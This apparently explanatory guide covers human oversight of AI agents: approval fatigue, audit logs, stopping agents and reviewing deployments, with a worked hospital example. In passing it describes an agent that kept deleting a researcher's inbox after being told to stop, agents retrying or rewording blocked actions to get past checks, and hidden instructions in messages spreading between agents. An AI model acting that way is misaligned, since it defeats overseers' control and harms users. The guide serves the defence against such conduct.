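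People also approve less as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for a programmer who is at the screen and can undo a bad edit. It would work less well for the shop, where the refund has usually gone out by the time anyone notices.

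Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of individual permission requests. That rate would be fine if 97% of the requests were safe, so Anthropic ran a controlled test. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

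Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped six that the check missed, so having a person review everything as well would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped by only about half a percentage point.

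Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automated checks the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and someone guarding a company's live database might be more careful. Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence, because users could choose between manual approval and automated checks, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

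People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that handled matters such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

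People who approved each action stopped about 60% of the overreach. Those who set rules stopped only about 40%, though they answered fewer requests (an average of 10.9 instead of 18). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was running. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, a person had approved 133. Owners who write rules for an agent should therefore use "never" for actions they already know they don't want.

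One likely reason for the gap between 60% and 13.6% is that problems were more common in Yan's experiment. More than a third of the actions there were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session. The people, tasks and requests also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself. But people tend to stop looking for things they rarely find, and the decline over long sessions fits that explanation. Most working agents rarely make bad requests, so Anthropic's figure is the safer guide for planning.

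### Two warning signs

IMDA suggests two ways to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. One is the *override rate*, the share of the agent's actions that reviewers reject or change. A low rate may mean they approve everything without looking. The other is how long reviewers take to decide, since very quick decisions may be a sign of fatigue or too much trust in the agent.

A low override rate can mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that reviewers miss many of them. If reviewers reject 3% of refunds, the agent may be wrong 3% of the time and they are catching every mistake, or it may be wrong 20% of the time and they are missing most of them.

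Short review times may mean only that the cases are easy or the requests clear. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the consequence of an action decided about five seconds faster than people who read the log, and they did not approve more unsafe requests. Slow reviews aren't necessarily careful either, because the reviewer may have left the request open while doing something else.

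The shop can find out more by planting requests that it knows are wrong, as Anthropic did, and counting how many the reviewers catch. The software must discard these requests even if someone approves them. The shop needs to plant many of them to measure the catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 8 of 20 has caught 40%, but their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. With 80 of 200, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. It is fairer to tell reviewers that tests take place, and to treat a poor result first as a sign that they have too many requests to check.

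### How many requests people can check

Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 approval requests a day, and a person needs 90 seconds to check each one properly. Checking them all would take 50 hours a day, which is more than six people could do in a normal working day, even without breaks. Checking only the riskiest 5%, or 100 requests, would take two and a half hours.

Checking fewer requests can also catch more mistakes. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 requests are wrong. Tired reviewers who check everything and catch 14% of the mistakes, as in Anthropic's test, would find five or six. Now suppose 30 of the 40 mistakes are among the riskiest 100 requests, and reviewers check only those. If they catch 60% of the mistakes there, because they have more time for each request and come across problems more often, they would find 18.

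This works only if the company can tell which requests are risky. If just 8 of the 40 wrong requests were in the riskiest 100, reviewers would again catch about five. The company can test its ranking by checking another 100 requests a day, drawn at random from the remaining 1,900, which takes a further two and a half hours. Careful checkers should find about one mistake every two days in that sample if the ranking works, and nearly two a day if it is poor.

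The other 1,800 requests would go ahead after automated checks alone. They should therefore all be actions that could safely run without approval.

Managers of people face a similar limit, called *span of control*, on how many workers one person can manage effectively. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that organisations need to know how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. That number depends on the work, so an owner should measure it using how long the reviewers take and what share of errors they catch.

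### When no reviewer is available

If the agent asks for approval at three in the morning, its request may go unanswered. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when supervisors are unreachable or when the agent tries something new that no approval rule covers. The shop could set this up as follows:

1. The surrounding program holds the refund and sends the request to the supervisor on duty.
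2. After 30 minutes without an answer, it sends the request to a deputy.
3. After another 30 minutes, the request expires, and the program treats this as a refusal.
4. The agent tells the customer that an employee will decide the next day.
5. The program blocks any further attempt to pay that refund, including in smaller amounts, until someone has looked at it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise designing agents so that a failure stops only part of their work. The shop's agent could keep answering questions about deliveries while refunds are on hold.

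Denying or ignoring a request can cause harm if the agent has already done half the job. Suppose it cancels a customer's replacement kettle and then asks for approval to refund the original. If nobody answers, the customer has neither a kettle nor the money. The agent should get approval for the whole plan before it does anything that is hard to undo. Reviewers may also be better at judging plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans probably contain more to disagree with, though, so the difference doesn't show how much more carefully people read them.

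The system should also bring in a person when it repeatedly blocks an agent's actions. Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, goes back to asking the user for approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Without a limit like this, an agent could keep trying variations of a blocked action until one got through.

### Stopping an agent from outside

Telling an agent to stop may not stop it. Yan describes an agent that a safety researcher had instructed to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and continued after the researcher told it to stop. A reliable stop, like a reliable limit, has to work outside the prompt, by acting on the program, accounts and connections around the model.

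To stop its agent completely, the shop would need to:

1. Cancel the agent's credentials, so that the payment and email systems reject anything it sends.
2. Shut down the program that runs the agent, along with any sub-agents.
3. Cancel emails and payments that are waiting to go out.
4. Save the logs and the agent's memory for the investigation.
5. Send new complaints to employees.

Cancelling credentials takes effect immediately only if the other systems check them on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a support agent that keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up, which lets an attacker use account functions that should need a check each time. If the shop's payment system worked that way, the agent could keep paying refunds after the owner had cancelled its access.

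Shutting the agent off completely is expensive, so an owner may hesitate to do it. If the agent handles 1,500 complaints a week and each takes an employee ten minutes, the shop would need 250 hours of work a week to replace it, or more than six full-time people. The owner should therefore have smaller options too, such as switching off refunds or returning the agent to drafting. IMDA also warns that staff may forget how to do a job after an agent takes it over, so employees should handle some complaints by hand every week to stay in practice.

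IMDA suggests matching the response to the severity of the alert. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, serious ones can pause the agent until a person has reviewed them, and a catastrophic fault may call for shutting the agent down and switching to a backup.

### Connecting each agent to a person

Once the agent has stopped, the owner has to find out what happened. That is much easier if the shop has set up the agent's identity and records in advance, which takes four steps:

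1. The shop gives the agent its own account and its own cryptographic key, a secret code that proves which program sent a request. If the agent used a supervisor's password instead, the payment system couldn't tell their actions apart. Agents shouldn't share keys either, because an attacker who steals a shared key can pose as any of them.
2. The shop enters the agent in a central register with its purpose, permissions and owner. Staff regularly compare the register with the agents actually running, and the shop's systems refuse access to any agent that isn't in it.
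3. When an employee gives the agent an instruction, the agent may do only what both of them have permission to do. Suppose it can pay refunds of up to $100, but a trainee can only look up orders. If the trainee asks it for a refund, the payment system refuses.
4. A program outside the agent records every action in a log that the agent cannot change. If the agent asks to delete log entries, the request waits until a person approves it.

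IMDA allows an agent's identity to point to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The register entry should always lead to a named owner, so that people know whom to call if the agent gets out of control. The entry has to change when that owner leaves.

The rule about permissions needs an adjustment for customers, who have no authority to pay refunds. The agent acts for an employee who gives it a task, but when a customer complains, it acts for the shop under limits the shop's owner has set. IMDA recommends recording which capacity the agent acted in. Without that record, the owner couldn't tell whether a refund followed from a customer's complaint or an employee's instruction.

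### A refund with no visible origin

Records become harder to follow when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the shop adds a second agent that only pays refunds. On Tuesday a supervisor tells the complaints agent to "look after everyone affected by Monday's late deliveries". It finds 60 orders and asks the payments agent to refund the delivery charge on each. A week later, the owner notices that one customer received far too much and finds this in the log:

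> Tuesday 14:02. Payments agent. Refund $95.00, order 6120. Completed.

The log entry identifies the last agent but not who asked for the refund. The supervisor's instruction may have been too vague, the complaints agent may have passed on the wrong amount, or the payments agent may have misread the right one. The customer's message could also have contained a hidden instruction. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the owner can't tell from the log which one is needed.

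*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem. Agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses an add-on from another company to contact an outside service. The log records B's call to the service, but not that A started the task or that B chose the add-on while running.

A more useful entry for the shop would include these fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Task** | Number 881, shared by everything that followed from the supervisor's instruction |
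| **Started by** | The supervisor, with the exact instruction |
| **Requested by** | The complaints agent: "refund delivery charge, $5.95" |
| **Carried out by** | The payments agent, with the version of its model |
| **Permission** | Refunds of up to $100 on Monday's late orders, until 6 p.m. on Tuesday |
| **Approval** | None required |
| **Result** | $95.00 paid |

The owner can now see that the complaints agent asked for $5.95, that the payments agent paid $95, and that the permission was too broad, since no delivery charge comes close to $100. To make sure these details exist, the shop can have the payment system reject any request that lacks a task number or the requester's name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise against letting agents delegate unapproved work unless someone has set an expiry time and the system records who granted each permission.

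Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well an auditor can trace responsibility from records. *Attribution completeness* is the share of actions for which the auditor can recover the full chain, and *attribution chain depth* is the average length of the chains recovered. Suppose the shop's agents pay 100 refunds. In 80, one person instructed one agent, and the log shows both. The other 20 passed through five parties, such as a person, two agents, an add-on and an outside service, but the log shows only the last two.

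Completeness is then 80%, and the average recovered depth is 2 instead of the true 2.6. The shop has complete records for its simplest refunds but none for the complicated ones, where it is most likely to need them. An owner should therefore calculate completeness separately for actions that passed through more than one agent.

### What the log has to contain

A log can list every completed action and still omit information an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log shows only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or reworded the email to get around the policy.

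One missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If the shop requires approval for refunds over $100 but the log doesn't record approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether a large refund followed the rule. Logging more events without that field wouldn't help. The owner should therefore start by listing the fields needed to check each rule.

The log must also be hard to falsify. Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection:

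- At level 0, someone can change entries without leaving a trace.
- At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but nothing cryptographically protects each one.
- At level 2, every entry includes a code calculated from the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the links that follow.
- At level 3, the system also signs entries digitally, so an outsider can verify them without having to trust the system that made them.

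Level 2 is weak if one person controls the whole log, because that person could change an entry and recalculate every code after it. For an agent that pays money, the shop should use level 3 and keep the signing key where neither the agent nor its developers can reach it. Even a signed log shows only which account acted, so if an attacker has taken over the agent, the log will contain genuine entries for actions the attacker ordered.

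Strong protection can add little delay. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that checks each tool request before it runs and keeps signed records at level 3. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per request, while a language model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless requests. But its records identify only the agent and session behind an action, not the whole chain of requests that led to it, so an organisation using Aegis would have to add the task numbers itself.

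Reconstructing a chain afterwards is a poor substitute. Nian and colleagues also describe a method that hides statistical patterns in each agent's text so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part. When the researchers removed all the agents' names from the output, the method attributed 21% to 24% of it to the right agent, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. That is still far too low to justify blaming anyone.

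### Where a chain should return to a person

Good records help after a mistake, but a long chain of agents can make mistakes more likely. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents tend to carry out any request that doesn't break a clear rule. A small misunderstanding can therefore grow unquestioned as a task passes from one agent to the next. They argue that agents should learn to recognise requests that are allowed but ambiguous, and query them or ask a person.

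The agent would still have to judge when it needs a person. Tomašev and colleagues also propose *liability firebreaks*, fixed points in a chain where an agent must either take on liability for everything that follows or stop and get new authority from a person. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, than for drafts.

An agent can't pay compensation, so in practice a company has to accept the liability. Suppose the shop's agent asks a courier firm's agent to collect a faulty kettle, and the courier's agent hires a local driver through a third company. The shop could let its agent go ahead without asking an employee if the courier has agreed by contract to pay for whatever its agent and subcontractors do. Otherwise, the shop's agent would have to stop and ask before the booking.

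Within one company, no outside party can take on the liability, so the firebreak becomes a rule about when an agent must check with a person. The shop might let the complaints agent pass on refunds of up to $10 each, but require the supervisor to confirm the full list if the total exceeds $500. Refunding delivery charges of $5.95 on 60 orders would cost $357, so the agents could proceed without confirmation. If the complaints agent had misread the instruction and asked for full refunds, the payment system would have stopped the request at the first order over $10.

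### What identity standards cannot do yet

Some of these records are difficult to create with organisations' existing identity systems, which were made for people and ordinary software. IMDA notes that these systems usually grant a fixed set of permissions, while an agent may need different ones for each task. They also tend to tie each account to one individual, and they do not work well for an agent that serves several people with different permissions, or for one that creates sub-agents, which may create more of their own.

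Two widely used standards, OAuth and SPIFFE, have gaps when applied to AI agents. OAuth lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) cites earlier work that found OAuth's permissions too broad for agents that exist briefly and make many requests. SPIFFE gives each piece of running software an identity that others can check. It verifies where the software is running but not which model is behind it, so a provider could replace the model without changing the agent's identity. It also doesn't connect the agent to a responsible person.

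Ramil and colleagues propose an identity that combines a fingerprint of the model, a record of its usual behaviour, a cryptographic key and a time-limited link to a human owner. In theory, this would cover the main gaps. But the fingerprint may be hard to obtain because most organisations rent their models from providers that keep the details secret.

Companies are also extending existing products and standards. IMDA mentions identity services for agents from Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud, and the addition of OAuth to MCP, the common standard for connecting agents to tools. Until such systems can follow a whole chain, the shop can avoid the hardest cases by running a separate agent for each group of employees who share the same permissions, giving sub-agents keys that expire when the task ends, and recording the model's version with every action.

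## Evaluating a proposed deployment

People who propose deploying an agent usually want it approved, so somebody else should make the decision. The reviewer can be an internal auditor or a manager from another department, as long as they don't report to the proposer or stand to gain from approval. They don't have to be an AI expert. The proposer supplies the evidence, and the reviewer checks enough of it to know whether to trust the rest.

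Reviewers can consult experts in areas they don't know well. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) describes a similar step called peer review, in which experts in the relevant field examine a project's risk assessment and supporting documents. For the shop's refund agent, reviewers might spend a day with an engineer and an afternoon with someone who has handled refunds for years.

### The questions and their order

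The cheapest questions come first, because a legal obstacle or a one-page procedure can settle the matter before anyone pays for a trial.

| Question | Evidence to demand | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **1. May software do this work?** | Legal advice, and one sentence on the result the agent should achieve | Refuse if law or policy reserves the work for a person. The proposer can rewrite a vague goal. |
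| **2. Does the task need an agent?** | A written procedure, tried on 30 cases its authors hadn't seen | Use a simpler tool if the procedure handles nearly all of them |
| **3. Who will answer for it?** | A signed acceptance, free hours in the owner's calendar, and a demonstration that the owner can stop the agent | Pause until somebody qualifies |
| **4. What is the worst it could do?** | A list of permissions taken from the agent's actual accounts, with a decision on each action | Remove the dangerous permission. Refuse if the agent needs it and nobody could catch a mistake in time. |
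| **5. Does it beat the alternatives?** | Trial results for every case, the limits set beforehand, and the full cost per case | Improve the agent and test it on new cases, or use the better alternative |
| **6. Can people control it?** | The share of planted mistakes that approvers catch, a timed stop, and one action traced back to a person | Repair and test again |
| **7. Who accepts the remaining risk?** | A description of the worst remaining outcomes, signed by someone with authority to accept them | Refuse |

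Demonstrations are better evidence than documents. A reviewer learns more by asking the owner to stop the agent and timing it than by reading a policy that staff can do so within two minutes. To check the trial results, the reviewer can pick ten cases that the proposer marked as correct and grade them again. Two wrong answers are enough to send the whole trial back.

The review ends in one of four verdicts: refuse, use a simpler tool, pilot within limits, or deploy. A pilot is right when the agent has passed the first four questions and somebody accepts the risk of a small test, but there is too little evidence on performance or control to justify full use. Deployment requires good answers to all seven questions, based partly on live work. Different parts of the work can also get different verdicts.

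Some problems rule out a deployment because the project team can't fix them. The law may reserve the decision for a person, a single missed mistake may be disastrous, or nobody with authority may be willing to accept the risk. The team can fix missing owners, excessive permissions and overworked approvers, but the reviewer should see the fixes working before approving any deployment.

Approval covers only the agent that the reviewer examined. Later changes reopen particular questions:

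- A change in the law reopens question 1.
- Logs that show the same steps in nearly every run reopen question 2, since a script may now be enough.
- A departing owner reopens question 3.
- A new tool, data source or permission reopens question 4.
- A new model or substantially rewritten instructions reopen question 5.
- A large rise in the number of cases reopens question 6, because approvers may run out of time.

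IMDA suggests reassessing the risks immediately when a critical change affects high-stakes decisions. The approval should also have an expiry date, since gradual changes may never trigger a review.

### Checklists for the pilot and for production

Digital NSW provides a 17-item checklist for use before a pilot and a 13-item one for use before production (full live use). They help find gaps, but like the agency's screening checklist, they give every item equal weight, so a reviewer has to decide which gaps should stop the project.

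Before a pilot, five items should be compulsory:

- success measures and exit criteria
- baseline figures, such as current processing times and error rates
- the agent's permissions to read, write and delete
- a shutdown method that works
- an owner whom people can identify.

Measuring the baseline is the easiest step to put off, but it is also the hardest to do later, because staff work differently once the agent is running and nobody can go back and time the old process. By contrast, the team can finish documenting why it chose a particular model after a small pilot has started.

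Nearly everything on the production checklist should be complete before launch, including confirming the gains from the pilot, updating the risk assessment, switching on monitoring, and testing manual takeover in conditions like those of the live system. If the pilot uses live systems, the reviewer should move two other items ahead of the pilot, auditing which tools the agent can reach and training the agent's owner. An agent with a forgotten permission to delete records can do as much damage in a pilot as in production.

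### Two established assessment tools

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and GovTech Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework both turn a description of a system into a list of requirements, but they use very different methods.

The Canadian assessment is a mandatory questionnaire for federal departments that automate administrative decisions. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The project's impact level depends on its risk score as a percentage of the maximum, and ranges from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before production, then publish the final version. They must also update it on a schedule and whenever the system's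 functions or scope change.

The level determines which safeguards are required. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a machine learning system for managing employment insurance work scored 30 points and was rated Level I, so the department needed neither a peer review nor a notice to clients.

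GovTech's framework, which Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) set out in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, starts from what an agent can do. Developers choose the agent's capabilities from a list of 13, which includes running code, making business transactions and sending official messages. Each capability is linked to entries in a risk register, which also covers risks from the agent's components and design. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, drops those below the organisation's thresholds, and adopts or adapts the controls listed for the rest.

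Khoo and colleagues assess two hypothetical agents. The first, which searches the web and writes research reports, has 38 applicable risks. Ten of them pass thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and those ten lead to 17 controls. The second, which builds web apps for people who can't program, has 48 applicable risks, and 25 of them pass a more cautious company's thresholds of 3 for both impact and likelihood.

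| | Canada's assessment | GovTech's framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed for** | Automated government decisions | Agents in any organisation |
| **Result** | One of four impact levels, with set requirements | A list of risks, each with technical controls |
| **Who sets the thresholds** | The central government | The organisation using it |
| **Most useful for** | Questions 1 and 7: rights, fairness and the effects on people | Questions 4 and 6: permissions, attacks and monitoring |

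Both scoring methods have weaknesses that a reviewer should correct for. The Canadian assessment deducts 15% from a project's risk score if the project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. Suppose a project scores 98 for risk, which is 58% of the maximum and puts it in Level III, where a person must make the final decision. With 61 mitigation points it stays in Level III, but a 62nd point lowers its risk score to 83.3, or 49%, and moves it to Level II, which doesn't have that requirement.

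The Canadian instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On a risk question, this gives an unknown risk the same score as the lowest one. A reviewer should instead assume the highest risk until the team finds out the answer.

GovTech's framework can drop serious risks, because a risk has to reach both the impact and likelihood thresholds to stay on the list. Suppose a team gives "the agent wipes the booking database" a 5 for impact and a 2 for likelihood. The thresholds from the research example would remove that risk, although it may be the one that matters most. A reviewer should keep every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

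GovTech's framework assumes there will be an agent. The Canadian questionnaire asks for the reasons for automation, but none of its six risk areas is devoted to an agent's tools and permissions. A public body could sensibly use both, after separately checking that the task needs an agent.

### A hospital's proposal, from start to finish

Suppose a hospital cancels 4,000 outpatient appointments a month because of staff illness and broken equipment, and its clerks find each patient a new time. A software company offers an agent that would do all the rebooking. The company estimates that the agent would save 1,000 hours a month, or 15 minutes per appointment. The hospital's quality manager, who doesn't work for the outpatient department, reviews the proposal. The figures are invented.

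**May software do this work?** Software may book appointments, but hospital policy reserves judgements about urgency for doctors and nurses. The manager therefore removes 200 urgent cases a month, such as suspected cancers, from the proposal.

**Does the task need an agent?** The manager has the clerks time their work for two weeks and write down how they do it.

| Type of case | Cases a month | Minutes each | Hours a month |
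|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 200 | 15 | 50 |
| Simple: any free time at the same clinic will do | 2,600 | 6 | 260 |
| Complicated: the patient needs a scan first, an interpreter or transport, or can come only at certain times | 1,200 | 20 | 400 |
| **Total** | **4,000** | | **710** |

The whole job takes 710 hours, so nothing could save 1,000 hours. For the simple cases, a script can text each patient three available times. If four in five patients choose one, the script saves 208 hours a month without a language model. Only the 1,200 complicated cases might need an agent.

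**Who will answer for it?** The head of outpatient booking will answer for the agent. They can change or stop it, and they used to do the clerks' job. They have handed the staff rota to a deputy, so they have five hours a week for the role. They accept the role in writing, on condition that a clerk approves every booking. The clinical director remains accountable for each patient's "see-by" date, the latest safe date for the appointment.

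**What is the worst it could do?** The manager goes through the agent's permissions one at a time.

| Action | Worst likely result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read a cancelled booking and the free times | Health information leaks | Runs freely, but code shows it only one patient's record at a time |
| Ask about dates, transport or interpreters, using set questions | A confused patient | Runs freely, up to three messages |
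| Hold free times for 24 hours | Other patients wait longer | Runs freely, for up to 100 patients at once |
| Confirm a booking and text the patient | A wasted appointment | Needs a clerk's approval |
| Book after the see-by date | An illness gets worse | Code blocks it, and a nurse decides |
| Answer a question about symptoms | Dangerous advice | Stays with people |
| Cancel another patient's appointment | Harm to a patient who wasn't involved | Stays with people |

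Symptoms are the hardest part because a patient may reply, "Tuesday is fine, though I'm getting more breathless," and the agent could book Tuesday and ignore the rest. So a clerk has to read every reply the same day and pass anything medical to a nurse. Reading 1,200 replies a month at 30 seconds each takes ten hours. Any other software that accepted free-text replies would need the same check.

**Does the agent beat the alternatives?** The hospital tries three options on 400 past cases in a copy of its booking system. In the fixed workflow, a model turns the patient's message into a list of requirements, and code searches for suitable times. Clerks earn $30 an hour, so each 20-minute case they handle costs $10 and each two-minute approval costs $1. Clerks catch half of the mistakes planted in a test.

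| | Running cost | Passed to clerks | Approvals, per case | Uncaught errors | Total cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | None | 100% | None | 2% | $12.40 |
| Fixed workflow | $0.20 | 55% | None | 1% | $6.90 |
| Agent alone | $0.80 | 20% | None | 3% | $6.40 |
| Agent with approval | $0.80 | 20% | $0.80 | 1.5% | $5.40 |

The totals are based on an assumed average cost of $120 per uncaught error. Six in ten errors need only another rebooking, which costs $20. The other four also waste a clinic slot, which brings the cost of each to $270.

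With approval, the agent is $1.50 cheaper per case than the workflow, or $1,800 a month. It also needs about three more hours a week from its owner, worth $650 a month at $50 an hour. That leaves a saving of about $1,150 a month, which is small for a hospital and depends heavily on the cost of errors. If the average error cost more than $420, the workflow would be cheaper even before counting the owner's time.

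A rare disaster could easily push the average that high. If one uncaught error in 1,000 caused $300,000 of harm, the average would rise from $120 to about $420. With 18 uncaught errors a month, this would happen about once every four and a half years, so neither the trial nor a pilot would be likely to reveal it. The hospital has to prevent such harm with the see-by rule and the daily check for symptoms.

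**Can people control it?** Approving 960 bookings takes 32 hours a month and reading the replies takes ten, so the clerks spend about two hours per working day on these checks. In a test, the owner stops the agent in three minutes, and the held times become free again within a day. The agent and the script together save about 464 hours a month after deducting the time for these checks, the cases passed to clerks and the owner's work. This is less than half the software company's estimate.

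**Who accepts the remaining risk?** The medical director signs for a pilot, but not for full use.

The manager's verdict is to leave the urgent cases with people, write a script for the simple ones, and pilot the agent on some of the complicated ones. The conditions are:

- The pilot lasts three months and covers two clinics, with about 900 complicated cases. Two similar clinics use the fixed workflow.
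- An experienced clerk who didn't approve the bookings rechecks them all and records what each error cost.
- A booking after the see-by date or an overlooked message about symptoms stops the pilot immediately.
- The agent's access expires on the last day unless the manager renews it.
- Full deployment requires an uncaught error rate of no more than 2%, an average error cost below $250, and a lower total cost than the workflow.

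The limit is $250 instead of $420 because the pilot will probably produce only about 14 uncaught errors, too few for a precise average. If the agent misses any of these targets, the hospital can extend the workflow to all its clinics.

### Three real deployments

IMDA's case studies are short and the companies helped to write them, so missing information doesn't prove that a company failed to do something. The missing information still limits what an outside reviewer could approve.

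**OCBC's source-of-wealth memos.** Private banks have to find out how clients made their money, partly to detect money laundering. At Bank of Singapore, an OCBC subsidiary, AI agents extract information from clients' documents, draft a memo using internal guidelines and benchmarks, and check it. Staff review the work after the agents have assessed the financial documents, and again at the end.

This is a sound use of language models, since the documents are messy and people make the decisions. It may not need agents as defined here, because a set workflow starts each narrow task and developers could probably fix the order of steps.

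The bank's stated aims are more consistent and complete analysis with less manual work, but the case study gives no figures on any of these. It also doesn't name the accountable owner or report how often staff correct the memos. The most worrying error would be an omission, because staff can check a figure in the memo against a tax return but may not notice that the memo leaves out the sale of a company. On the published facts, a reviewer could approve a pilot that tests whether staff notice deliberate omissions in some memos, and would need the results before approving full deployment.

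Most of the work of Terminal 3's payroll agent looks rule-based. Every month, it handles gross and net salaries, compulsory contributions, expense claims and account details. The monthly credential already fixes the contribution rates and expense limits.

It's hard to tell what the language model contributes. All sensitive calculations happen inside secure hardware, and the model receives only reference codes for employees and general reasons for any flags, so ordinary code must calculate the salaries. The model may choose the order of steps or handle unusual claims, but the case study gives no example of a decision that needs a language model.

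It also omits the number of employees, the error rate, any comparison with normal payroll software, and whether a person checks the final transfer. That transfer is capped at total base salary plus an unstated margin. If salaries came to $500,000 and the margin were 5%, up to $25,000 in wrong payments could go through without exceeding the cap. Terminal 3 sells privacy infrastructure, so the project may also serve to demonstrate its products. The project's controls are impressive and would suit an agent that had to move money, but a simpler tool would be the better choice unless the company could show which cases a script can't handle.

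Stability Solutions' 26 agents write daily briefings, fix network problems, help write code and act as personal assistants. Their wide access to company information lets them coordinate teams, for example by telling engineers about a marketing campaign before the engineers schedule an upgrade.

That is a real benefit, but such wide access conflicts with least privilege. An instruction hidden in a document that one agent reads could reach another agent that can change the network. In the same framework, IMDA advises OpenClaw users to give several agents narrow roles and avoid a single all-powerful agent. Stability has several agents, but they share so much information that part of the protection is lost.

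Howard, the company's agent for dealing with outsiders, has a separate memory, but the internal agents choose what goes into it. If one of them mistakes a confidential document for a harmless one and adds it, only Howard's instructions and the employees who vet incoming messages can keep a stranger from getting it. A person or a fixed rule should decide what goes into Howard's memory.

The case study doesn't identify the agents' owners or the actions that need approval. It also doesn't explain who responds at night, how to stop one agent without disrupting the others, or whether anything has gone wrong. A reviewer should reject the package of 26 agents and ask for separate proposals, starting with the agents that can change live systems. The briefing agent might be approved within a day.

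### How reviews go wrong

A single missing item on a checklist can make a deployment unsafe. A team could complete 16 of Digital NSW's 17 pilot items and still have no way to shut the agent down. A completed item may also show only that a document exists. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised the mitigation questions in Canada's assessment for checking only whether the designers have documented processes for handling unexpected effects. It also objected to subjective yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of a decision are very high. Canada may have improved the questions since then, but any questionnaire that the proposer fills in has this weakness.

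The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises filling in the questionnaire with people from several fields, which helps because the questions cover clients, business processes, data and system design.

Benefits are easy to exaggerate when the seller estimates them. Cyber Sierra, another company in IMDA's framework, reports that its agents cut the time needed to answer a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. These questionnaires usually have hundreds of questions. If a person spent one minute checking each of 300 answers, that would add five hours. The saving would still be large, but the job would take 21 times as long as the reported 15 minutes.

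Saving time may not reduce costs. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from the UK's public spending watchdog, warns that the substantial financial savings promised from AI have not yet appeared in government or business. Saving a few minutes on many separate tasks rarely frees a useful block of time, and faster drafting doesn't help much if the draft then waits a week for approval. A reviewer should therefore ask what the organisation will do with the hours it saves. The hospital's 464 hours are worth $13,920 a month at the clerks' wage only if the hospital can reduce overtime, leave vacancies unfilled or give the clerks other useful work.

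Some organisations name the owner after approving the agent. IMDA's advice to take steps to ensure human accountability "once the 'green light' is given" could encourage this, though IMDA may only mean that accountability has to continue during deployment. An owner named after approval has had no say in the agent's permissions and will find it awkward to object. At the hospital, the manager asked early, so the owner's condition that clerks approve every booking became part of the design.

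Pilots also tend to grow. The National Audit Office lists pilots "drifting into live use without proper controls" among the main pitfalls. Each step can seem too small to need a review. A third clinic asks to join the hospital's pilot, then a fourth, and by the time there are six, the clerks have about three times as many bookings to approve. Expiring access and a cap on cases prevent this better than a calendar reminder, because the agent stops unless somebody extends the pilot. The National Audit Office also recommends making clear how the evidence will lead to a decision to stop, scale or redesign. It expects some pilots to fail, so a reviewer who never sees a failure should question whether anyone is measuring the results.

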